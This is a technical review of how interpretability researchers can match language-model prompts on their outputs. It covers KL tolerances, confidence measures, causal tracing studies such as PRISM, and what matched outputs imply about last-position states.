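A researcher can get an upper reference by pairing each prompt with a random, unrelated prompt from the same collection. If a tolerance accepts many of these pairs, a match is not very informative. This can happen when most prompts have the same answer. On one of the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same answer for 99 of 100 patients, so almost any two prompts would match on the top token, and many might also have a small KL.

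Prompts with a known right answer are a useful check on the chosen tolerance. When Yang, Levy and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender raised the average KL by 7.67 compared with paraphrases, while making the patient one year older raised it by only 0.016. A good tolerance should reject nearly all the gender-swapped pairs and accept most of the pairs that differ by one year of age.

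Suppose the noise is 0.001 and the median KL is 0.02 for paraphrases and 3 for unrelated pairs. A tolerance of 0.01 or 0.02 would be easy to defend, but a tolerance of 1 would not. These numbers don't determine an exact tolerance, so it makes sense to repeat the internal comparison at two or three defensible tolerances and check whether the result holds.

### Why a borrowed threshold means little

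All three references depend on the model and the task. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measured how much BF16 probabilities differed between hardware configurations. On one set of competition maths problems, the average maximum divergence was 0.010 for Qwen3-8B and 0.032 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a second set, the average was lower for both models but rose from 0.016 to 0.019 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A tolerance just above the noise for one model could therefore be below the noise for another.

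Even within one model, the same KL can describe quite different changes. If two tokens share all the probability equally, a KL of 0.05 corresponds to one of them dropping from 0.50 to about 0.35. If the leading token starts at 0.99, the same KL corresponds to a drop to about 0.92. The second drop is less than half as large, but it raises the other token's probability almost eightfold, from 0.01 to about 0.08, and changes the gap between the two logits by 2.1, compared with 0.6 in the first case.

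The reason is clearest for small changes. If each logit changes by a small amount d_i, then

KL ≈ ½ Σ_i P(i) (d_i − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average change, weighted by *P*. This is half the variance of the logit changes. When one token has nearly all the probability, it also determines the average, so its own term is close to zero and the other terms have almost no weight. A half-unit change in the gap between two logits gives a KL of about 0.03 if the tokens start level. If the first starts 15 units ahead, the KL is about 0.00000005.

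Prompts with very confident predictions can pass almost any KL rule even when their logits differ considerably, and a small KL does not guarantee that the model's internal states are close. A single tolerance for a mixed collection will be too loose for the confident prompts. One remedy is to group prompts by the probability of their top token and compute the references separately for each group.

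### Which tokens to include

The formula covers the whole vocabulary, but a few tokens often contribute most of the sum. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age affect film recommendations. They wrote pairs of dialogues that ended with the same request for five films and differed only in that one contained hints, such as a mention of the holiday Kwanzaa. They then compared the next-token distributions at the first token of the answer in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

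They chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence because KL can become arbitrarily large when the first token of a film title is quite likely after one dialogue and almost impossible after the other. In the high-divergence samples they inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90 per cent of the total divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. These tokens were the beginnings of titles associated with the group, not common function words.

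This suggests that 20 tokens may be enough to spot a large difference, but not necessarily to establish a match, since the small divergence between well-matched prompts could be spread over many more tokens. Saving the full set of logits avoids this problem. If only the top *k* are available, a researcher can keep every token on either prompt's list and merge the rest into one "other" category. Merging tokens never increases KL, so the result is a lower bound on the true value.

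Yan and colleagues used the divergence to find the layers responsible for the difference. They copied the final token's state at one layer from the run with hints into the neutral run, then scored the layer by how much of the divergence disappeared:

score = 1 − JSD(patched, hinted) / (JSD(neutral, hinted) + 0.005)

They limited the score to values between 0 and 1. The choice of measure made only a moderate difference, since a symmetric version of KL or total variation picked out seven to nine of the same top ten layers.

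The score would not work for output-matched pairs, though. With P4 as the neutral prompt and P5 as the hinted one, the divergence is 0.00006. A patch that changes nothing would score 0.99, because the constant 0.005 is so much larger than the divergence. Yan and colleagues avoid this by dropping the 40 per cent of samples with the lowest divergence, but a study of matched outputs would need to keep those samples.

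Some studies compare only the probabilities of the possible answers to a question. Yang, Levy and colleagues, for instance, calculate KL over the answer options. This removes irrelevant differences but can also hide relevant ones. If two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 after one prompt and 0.004 and 0.002 after another, rescaling each pair to add up to 1 makes the pairs identical. Adding an "other" category for the remaining probability prevents this.

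A tolerance chosen for the answer options may also not suit a wider set of tokens. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compared prompts with the same meaning and found that the log-probabilities of right and wrong options differed between prompts by similar amounts, while those of tokens that were not options differed much less.

Spelling variants and synonyms cause the reverse problem, a large KL between prompts whose predictions mean the same thing. In the earlier example with "computer" and "PC", Q1 and Q2 differ only in how they split the same total probability between the two words. KL(Q1 ‖ Q2) is 0.365 over the separate tokens and zero once the two words are pooled. Pooling makes sense if the question is about meaning, but it weakens the match inside the model, as does counting "D" with and without a space as one answer.

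### One token or several

KL extends naturally to answers of several tokens. As Cao and Vempala set out in a proof, the KL over *k* tokens is the sum of the KLs at each step:

KL(k tokens) = Σ_t E[ KL( P(· | w_1 … w_{t−1}) ‖ Q(· | w_1 … w_{t−1}) ) ]

Here *t* runs from 1 to *k*, the *w*s are the tokens generated so far, and *E* is the average over continuations sampled after the first prompt. If one prompt leads to "New York" and the other to "New Delhi", the first term may be close to zero, but the second will be large.

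The tolerance has to grow with the number of tokens. Twenty steps at 0.01 nats each add up to 0.2 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an event to differ by up to 0.32. Averaging over tokens can be misleading, because later tokens are often nearly certain whatever the prompt was. For example, the end of a long name follows from its beginning, so a low average can hide a large difference at the first token.

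Both prompts need to be scored on the same continuations, because if the model generates separate text for each prompt, noise alone can make the two runs diverge. Khatri found that changing the batch size in BF16 led to a different token for the same prompt in 25 per cent of cases by the twentieth generated token, but never did so in FP32. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different answers.

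Scoring fixed continuations does not remove all the noise. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) used one software system to write answers to maths problems and another to score them, with the same model weights in both. In BF16 the mismatch between the systems grew with the length of the answer, and in FP16 it was about 24 times smaller. The lower bound for a multi-token tolerance should therefore come from repeated runs on continuations of the same length.

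The later terms in the sum also depend on states the model computes after the prompt ends. A study that compares only last-position states needs its closest match at the first token of the answer. It can use the longer continuations to check that both prompts lead to the same answer.

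## Matching on confidence

A confidence match ignores which token comes first and compares only how concentrated the two next-token distributions are. The simplest measure of this is the probability of the top token. Another is the margin, the gap between two tokens' logits, which equals the log ratio of their probabilities:

margin(a, b) = z_a − z_b = ln( p(a) / p(b) )

Entropy takes every token into account:

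H = −Σ_i p(i) ln p(i)

The entropy of a distribution over tokens is 0 if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is about 1.1 nats for three tokens and 10.8 nats for the vocabulary of the OPT models.

Here are the measures for the six made-up prompts.

| Prompt | Top token | Its probability | Margin over runner-up | Margin of Sweden over Norway | Entropy |
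|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Sweden | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| P2 | Sweden | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| P3 | Sweden | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| P4 | Sweden | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| P5 | Norway | 0.41 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 1.05 |
| P6 | Norway | 0.70 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.80 |

P1 and P2 agree on all three measures if the margin is measured against the runner-up, which is "Norway" for P1 and "Denmark" for P2. If it is always measured against "Norway", the margin is 1.25 for P1 and 1.95 for P2. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses a fixed alternative. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the margin is the logit of "Virginia" minus the logit of "Milan". Even if this margin is large, the logit of "Maryland" could be only slightly below that of "Virginia". The study also drops prompts whose margin is too small, but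 this filter doesn't match the remaining prompts, which can still have very different margins.

P1 and P6 have the same entropy, but one leads to "Sweden" and the other to "Norway", so equal confidence alone is not an output match. It is more useful when combined with a top-token match, where it removes pairs such as P1 and P3.

The measures can also contradict each other. Suppose one prompt splits the probability evenly between two tokens, and another gives 0.50 to one token and 0.01 to each of 50 others. The top token has a probability of 0.50 in both cases. The model is more confident after the first prompt by entropy (0.69 against 2.65), but after the second by margin (3.91 against 0). A study of two competing answers should probably match on margin, and a study of how many candidates the model leaves open should match on entropy.

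As with KL, one tolerance can cover quite different changes. Top-token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 are as far apart as 0.60 and 0.51. But if only two tokens share the probability, the margin differs by 2.4 in the first pair and by less than 0.4 in the second.

### Confidence in words

Some researchers ask the model how sure it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions. In a separate run, each model rated its confidence in its answers on a ten-step scale. The ratings correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence the researchers calculated from the token probabilities.

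Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link in 30 models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. The average correlation was 0.135 on single items. It rose to 0.48 when they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, so agreement between averages is weak evidence of agreement on any single item.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also concludes that stated confidence is more than a readout of log-probabilities. A model can state "90 per cent" confidence in its answers to two prompts while giving those answers quite different probabilities. Token probabilities are the better measure for comparing last-position states, because the model calculates them from those states and produces the confidence rating later, from another state.

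### What equal entropy leaves open

A model can be equally unsure about two prompts for different reasons. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model should be unsure only if it lacks the knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, so more knowledge would not remove the uncertainty.

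Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a small model's activations reveal why it is uncertain about the next token, using a larger model as a proxy for the truth. If the larger model was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. But the two models' entropies were strongly correlated, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the small model's entropy. To prevent this, they trained separate probes on narrow bands of that entropy, such as 2 to 3, within which the correlation was negligible. They also balanced the data by the token before the prediction, since entropy is often high after certain tokens, such as a full stop.

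Across the pairs of models, linear probes scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that predictions with similar entropy can come from clearly different states. Matching within a band one unit wide is still loose, and all six made-up prompts would fit inside one such band.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared states at equal entropy more directly. They gave a chat model conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or another model's. For each kind of conversation, they grouped internal states by the entropy of the next-token prediction and averaged each group. At the same entropy, the averages for the two kinds of conversation pointed in nearly unrelated directions. However, pushing the model's activations along the directions that tracked entropy in its own text barely changed the output entropy. The model's states therefore differ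 at equal confidence, but these directions may play little part in determining its confidence.

A model's internal activity can differ between two prompts because it is more confident on one of them. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) reports that more neurons are active when entropy is high, so a count of active neurons would separate prompts with high-confidence answers from prompts with low-confidence ones even if nothing else differed. It also reports responses with similar entropy but quite different sets of active neurons, and matching on entropy would not remove those differences.

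### PRISM's four kinds of prediction

The example about Astrid Lindgren's birthplace comes from Saynova and colleagues, who developed PRISM, a method for sorting a model's predictions by how it probably reached them. Earlier researchers had studied 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and concluded that it recalls facts in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these completions might rely on a shallow cue. About 365, including some of the 510, had subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

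They built datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, with four kinds of prediction. In the table, "appears" means that a prediction is among the model's top three.

| Scenario | Selection | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subject; prediction appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" |
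| Heuristics recall | Invented subject; prediction appears for at least five wordings and one type of cue explains it | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" |
| Exact fact recall | More popular subject; correct prediction appears for at least five wordings and no cue explains it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

They checked for three types of cue. The answer may overlap with the name, as when "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" leads to "Hell". The name may suggest a country, which they tested with prompts such as "[X] is a common name in the following country:". The wording may also favour one answer for any subject, which they tested by replacing the name with "He" or "She". They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of whether the model had memorised a fact. The filters missed some cases. For example, GPT-2 XL gave philosophy as the field of the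 invented "Nina Schopenhauer".

Saynova and colleagues call a prediction "confident" if it appears across different wordings. This doesn't measure probability, so a third-ranked prediction with a low probability can qualify. The four groups also don't match under any of the three rules, because they contain different answers.

To find out which parts of the model each kind of prediction depends on, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually lowers the probability of the original prediction. Then they restored states from the clean run at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the probability came back.

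For exact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in the earlier work. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the final prompt token had the largest effect. Heuristics recall had no clear peak. The two Llama models led to essentially the same conclusions.

In GPT-2 XL, they also tried attention knockout, which stops the final position from attending to chosen positions. They applied it to nine layers at a time. Blocking the subject reduced the prediction's probability by up to 80 per cent for exact recall, 40 per cent for guesswork and 7 per cent for generic text. It had little effect on average for heuristics recall. When the wording alone suggested the answer, blocking the subject made the prediction more likely.

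Next, they mixed 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics recall and 330 of guesswork. Causal tracing results for the mixture again peaked at the subject's last token, although 67 per cent of the sample was not exact recall. A researcher who saw only the average could conclude that the model recalls a stored fact in all these cases.

Saynova and colleagues suspect that exact recall dominates the average because the model tends to be more confident in those cases. Their main results come from the highest-probability predictions in each group. When they repeated the tracing on the lowest-probability predictions, the final token's state had larger effects. They suggest that their test for confidence may need improvement, or that the model behaves differently when probabilities are low. Either way, differences in probability could explain part of the contrast between recall and guesswork.

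### Evidence since PRISM

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) came closer to an output-matched comparison. Pythia-1.4B continued the openings of human-written sentences, always choosing the most likely token, until it began to repeat a phrase. A second prompt contained the phrase twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated tokens, but at first the model gave these tokens a much lower probability after the second prompt.

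Mahaut and Franzon treat the gap in confidence as a sign of different processing, but the gap alone is weak evidence because one mechanism could produce both high and low probabilities. Their results on attention heads are more informative. One head in layer 8 contributed towards the repetition after the natural prompts and against it after the constructed ones. As the repetitions continued, entropy fell to low values in both conditions, but the number of heads contributing against the repetition increased only after the constructed prompts. A difference in confidence therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole contrast, although Mahaut and Franzon did not match confidence at each step.

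Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) returned to factual prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using the newer models LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They divided wrong answers by how much the output changed when they blocked attention to the prompt's subject. An error such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" depends on a strong link between the name and the city. Other errors depend little on the subject, as a guess about an unfamiliar person might.

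The table gives their LLaMA results for telling correct answers from each kind of error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What they used | Errors linked to the subject | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the last-position state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Correct answers and subject-linked errors both had low entropy, and information moved through the model in much the same way for both. The other errors had higher entropy and weaker information flow from the subject. The internal difference was therefore much larger where confidence also differed, which fits the suspicion about PRISM. But the sorting method may have contributed to this pattern. A confident prediction probably has more room to change when the model loses access to the subject, so confident errors may have been more likely to be classified as subject-linked.

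Confidence does not show whether the model has the right answer stored. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors on questions a model could otherwise answer consistently from errors on questions it could not. They found confident errors in both groups. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the output, reduced errors by up to 22 per cent in the first group and by less than 8 per cent in the second.

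### Dividing by the drop or matching the prompts

PRISM deals with unequal probabilities by division, an approach that Saynova and colleagues adapted from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). They divide the probability that a patch restores by the probability that the noise removed:

normalised effect = (p(patched) − p(noised)) / |p(clean) − p(noised)|

In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. If a patch raised it to 0.462, the normalised effect would be 0.5. If noise reduced the answer's probability on another prompt from 0.05 to 0.03 and a patch raised it to 0.04, the normalised effect would again be 0.5. The unadjusted effects would be 0.461 and 0.01, so the first prompt would count 46 times as much in a plain average of them.

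Division weakened the peak in PRISM's mixed sample but did not remove it. One reason may be that a third of the sample can still produce a peak if the other two thirds have no strong effect at that position. Researchers still use this correction. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) normalises its tracing results because the drop caused by noise varies widely between models.

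Normalised effects are still not directly comparable at different levels of confidence, because softmax is not linear. Suppose a patch restores exactly half of the lost log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in both examples. The probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.099, a normalised effect of 0.11. For the other prompt, where the model is less confident, the probability rises to 0.039, a normalised effect of 0.44, which is four times as large.

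Dividing by a small drop also magnifies noise. If the drop is 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the patched probability changes the result by 0.5. Some low-probability predictions in PRISM had normalised effects above 1 or below −1, and Saynova and colleagues capped those effects.

Matching avoids both problems by comparing only prompts that start with similar probabilities. For causal tracing, the probabilities after adding noise should also be similar, because the probabilities before and after noise together set the range that a patch can restore. Some prompts will have no match, however, and the remaining ones may be unusual. Matching also does not remove other selection effects, such as bias from keeping only correct answers in one group.

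A researcher can also reverse the link between confidence and the property under study. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does this for the probability of whole sentences. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so the study trains a probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probe relied on probability alone, its accuracy on new sentences should fall to chance.

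### Changing the temperature afterwards

It may seem easier to make the probabilities equal after the model has run. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number τ, the temperature, before softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose two prompts produce the logits from the earlier doubling example, 4, 2 and 0 for the first and 2, 1 and 0 for the second. Applying a temperature of 2 to the first prompt's logits makes the two distributions identical, so their KL divergence is zero. The temperature does not change any attention head output, MLP output or last-position state, because the model has already calculated them. Any internal difference that came with the unequal confidence remains. The temperature affects later computation only if the model samples a token from the new distribution and continues from it.

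Temperature scaling has a legitimate use in calibration, which brings a model's probabilities closer to how often it is right. Kumaran and colleagues found that a temperature of 4.1 worked best for GPT-4o. With two options, a logit gap of 4.1 gives the leading option a probability of 0.98 before scaling and 0.73 after.

Even applying the same temperature to every prompt can create or break a match. In the earlier example, one prompt gave two tokens 0.50 each, and the other gave one token 0.50 and 50 others 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the top-token probability stays at 0.50 for the first prompt but falls to 0.12 for the second. A temperature of 1 is a sensible default for matching because it leaves the model's logits unchanged.

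Models can do something similar internally. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that raise the output entropy with little effect on which token ranks highest. They write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. This lengthens the hidden state vector, so the normalisation step before the unembedding scales down the rest of it, and the logits move closer together. Here a change in confidence does reflect a change in computation, possibly one that happens after the model has computed its answer.

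### Matching pairs or matching sets

Two sets of prompts can have the same average confidence even if no individual pair matches. Suppose the top-token probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.9 in the next. Each set averages 0.7, but the prompts in each pair differ by 0.4. A researcher could swap partners to get two exact matches, unless the original partners belong together for another reason, such as asking about the same fact.

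The kind of match a study needs depends on what it compares. If it patches states from one prompt into its partner or measures the distance between the two prompts' states, each pair has to match. If it compares group averages, matched sets may be enough. For example, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average state of 25 low-confidence trials from that of 25 high-confidence trials. They did not need to pair trials by choice, but they roughly balanced how often the model chose each of the four options in the two groups so that the vector would not mainly represent a preference for one option.

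Matching mean confidence is not always enough, even when comparing sets of prompts. A set with top-token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 has the same mean as a set with two of 0.75. But if only two tokens share the probability, the average entropy is 0.44 nats for the first set and 0.56 for the second, so an internal measure that follows entropy would differ between them. It is safer to match the whole spread of confidence values, for example by taking equal numbers of prompts from each set within narrow confidence bands.

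### Showing that two sets match

A non-significant difference in average confidence does not show that two conditions match, though researchers sometimes treat it that way. A small or noisy sample can easily miss a real difference, so weaker data make a false match more likely.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the difference is small. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable difference, say 0.05 in top-token probability, then tests separately whether the true mean difference is above −0.05 and whether it is below 0.05. The sets count as equivalent only if both results are statistically significant. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

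In these made-up cases, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Pairs | Mean difference | 90 per cent interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.22 | no | no |
| 400 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 to 0.013 | yes | yes |

With 10 pairs, a difference of 0.2 is still possible, even though the ordinary test finds no significant difference. With 10,000 pairs, the difference is almost certainly real but too small to matter under the chosen limit. As with a KL tolerance, repeated runs and paraphrases can help set this limit, and the researcher should choose it before looking at the result.

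The equivalence test in the table applies only to the mean. If the differences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation of 0.20 means that about four in five of the 400 pairs still differ by more than 0.05. A study that requires matched pairs has to apply its tolerance to each pair.

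## What an output match already fixes inside the model

Matching rules compare only outputs, but they still limit how far two prompts' internal states can differ. A top-token match allows any last-position state within a large region. A match on the log-probabilities of all tokens almost completely determines that state, because a researcher can work it out from them.

### From log-probabilities back to the state

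Let *u* be the last-position state after the model's final normalisation step, and *w_j* the unembedding column for token *j*. Softmax then gives

ln p(j) = w_j · u − ln Σ_i exp(w_i · u)

The last term is the same for every token. Subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary removes it and leaves the centred log-probability

c_j = (w_j − w̄) · u

where w̄ is the average column. The centred log-probabilities are therefore a linear function of the state. Some models add a constant to each token's logit, but it is the same for both prompts and cancels when a researcher compares them.

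If two prompts with states *u* and *u′* have identical output distributions, then (w_j − w̄) · (u − u′) is zero for every token *j*. The two states can therefore differ only in a direction that changes no centred log-probability. If the centred unembedding matrix has full rank, no such direction exists, and the states must be equal.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves the same linear relation using ratios to one reference token instead of the average. A fairly small set of tokens is enough to recover the state. For example, GPT-2 has a state of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If two prompts give exactly the same log-probabilities for 769 suitably chosen tokens, their states are the same, and so are the other 49,488 log-probabilities. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) makes the underlying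 point that a model's possible outputs occupy a space with at most as many dimensions as its state.

For an approximate match, let |c − c′| be the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of centred log-probabilities. Then

|c − c′| / σ_max ≤ |u − u′| ≤ |c − c′| / σ_min

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the centred matrix, which are the largest and smallest factors by which it can stretch a vector. If they are 2 and 0.1, and the log-probability distance is 0.1, the states are 0.05 apart when they differ in the direction with the strongest effect on the output, and 1 apart when they differ in the direction with the weakest.

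### Conditions on the derivation

The derivation applies to the state after normalisation. Many models use RMS normalisation, which sets a vector's length to a fixed value and keeps its direction (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025). Even an exact output match therefore does not determine the vector's length before this step. Euclidean distance between unnormalised states may include a difference that has no effect on the prediction. Cosine distance avoids this because it ignores length.

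The rank condition can hold and still be of little use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on the logits, so dividing by the smallest singular value gives a very weak limit on the state. These directions still account for a substantial part of the length of the model's internal vectors, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025).

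Entropy-regulating neurons write to the smallest singular directions of the unembedding. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) attributes about 80 per cent of their effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, and about 40 per cent in Pythia, to normalisation scaling down the rest of the state.

A close match therefore forces the near-invisible component to have about the same length after both prompts, but its direction can differ. Suppose this component makes up 30 per cent of the squared length of each normalised state. If it pointed in opposite directions in the two states and everything else were equal, their cosine similarity would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The cosine distance would then be 0.6, even though the outputs were practically the same. Before interpreting a final-layer difference, it helps to measure how much of it lies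 in the near-invisible directions.

Some models also cap their logits. Gemma 2, for example, passes them through a smooth function that keeps them between −30 and 30, so the capped logits are no longer a linear function of the state. A researcher who has saved the logits can invert the function before centring them.

Rounding can also make two slightly different states produce the same stored probabilities. As with KL, it is safer to work from the logits, which differ from the log-probabilities only by a constant that centring removes.

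### Why different prompts don't match exactly

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts give different last-position states with probability one over the model's random starting parameters. The theorem covers transformers that attend only backwards and have real-analytic components (a strong form of smoothness), a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Training must start from parameters drawn from a continuous distribution and take a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

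The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as an equation in two variables usually describes a curve and not an area. Finding one parameter setting that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or length, the setting can make the state depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ only at an earlier token, it can make one attention head copy information from the first mismatch to the final position.

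The set of parameters that give two prompts the same state therefore has no volume, so a random starting point has zero probability of being in it. Since there are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, this holds for all pairs at once. A gradient descent step cannot map a set with volume into one without any, so training doesn't give two prompts the same state either.

The assumptions fit real models fairly well but not perfectly. All 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use real-analytic activation functions. The OPT models use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so they fall outside the formal result. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to Adam, a more common training algorithm than plain gradient descent. But it assumes exact arithmetic and excludes common practices such as gradient clipping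 and low-precision updates.

Experiments still support the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in each of six models and found no collisions. Von Strauss also found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

Two different states could produce the same distribution if they differed only in something that normalisation or the unembedding removes. The same argument about smooth functions probably makes this just as unlikely. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find two different prompts with exactly the same next-token distribution, so in practice they match outputs within some tolerance. If a computed KL divergence is exactly zero, the likely reason is rounding.

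The theorem also affects how to interpret probe results. If the last-position state differs for every pair of prompts, it contains enough information in principle to identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with an algorithm that recovers the text from one layer's states at all positions. It exactly reconstructed all 100 of their 20-token test prompts in GPT-2 Small. A probe that can tell two output-matched prompts apart may therefore be detecting the difference in their text, which the state retains however the model reached its answer.

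### Tests with the same next token

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested prompts designed to have the same next token. In one set of tests, the prompts gave a few worked translations or sums and ended with a new one to complete. The prompts in each pair differed only in the separator before the answer. For example, the model should continue both "House ->" and "House :" with the French word for "house". These tests used four separators and about 140,000 pairs.

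Another test used 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time. The table gives the smallest Euclidean distance between any two last-position states.

| Test | Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, different separators | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 |
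| | Mistral-7B | 0.207 | 1.056 | 2.348 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 4.375 | 6.974 | 17.328 |
| Arithmetic, different separators | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.222 | 1.664 | 4.362 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 4.447 | 8.497 | 37.262 |
| "Lazy dog", different passages | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.012 | 0.265 | 3.494 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 0.087 | 2.302 | 18.913 |

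All the distances are far above one millionth, the collision threshold that Nikolaou and colleagues show. This answers their question about collisions, but we can infer little about mechanisms from the distances.

The first-layer distances depend heavily on the test's design. In the separator tests, the prompts end in different tokens, so their final positions start from different vectors. In the "lazy dog" test, the prompts have the same length and last token, so only attention to the earlier passage can separate the states. This probably explains why Llama's smallest first-layer distance is about 15 times as large in the translation test as in the "lazy dog" test.

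Von Strauss found that raw distances between state vectors grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer. When he divided the distances by the average vector length at each layer, they stayed roughly stable. The larger distances towards the last layer of Phi-4-mini may also reflect longer vectors, so they are not evidence that the model's processing diverges there. The table gives only the smallest distances, so typical pairs could be much farther apart.

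These tests also held only the top token fixed, so differences in the probability of "dog" or of less likely tokens would be enough to separate the final states.

A non-zero distance alone is not evidence of a different mechanism, because the theorem predicts a non-zero distance for every pair of prompts. A model presumably completes the sentence about the fox from memory after nearly any passage, yet its states still differ. In Llama and Mistral, most of the closest pairs in the general collection were nearly identical pieces of Python code, with one or more extra line breaks at the end of one of them. The final states of one such pair in Llama were still 1.27 apart.

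### What a small KL leaves open

Rare tokens contribute little to KL divergence, so a distribution match under KL constrains the state less than one might expect, even though it sounds much stricter than a top-token match.

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) after one prompt and one in a billion (10⁻⁹) after the other. Its log-probability differs by ln(1,000), or 6.9. The token contributes 10⁻⁶ × 6.9 to the KL, and the slightly higher probabilities of the other tokens subtract about 10⁻⁶, for a total of roughly 0.000006 nats. Reversing the order of the prompts gives about 0.000001 nats, so a rule that requires a small KL in both directions would also accept the pair.

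The table compares KL with the log-probability distance |c − c′| for this case and for some of the made-up prompts. The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Pair | KL | Log-probability distance |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 0.069 | 0.98 |
| P1, P3 | 0.188 | 1.09 |
| P4, P5 | 0.00025 | 0.035 |
| One token falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | 0.000006 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 tokens fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | 0.0059 | 216 |

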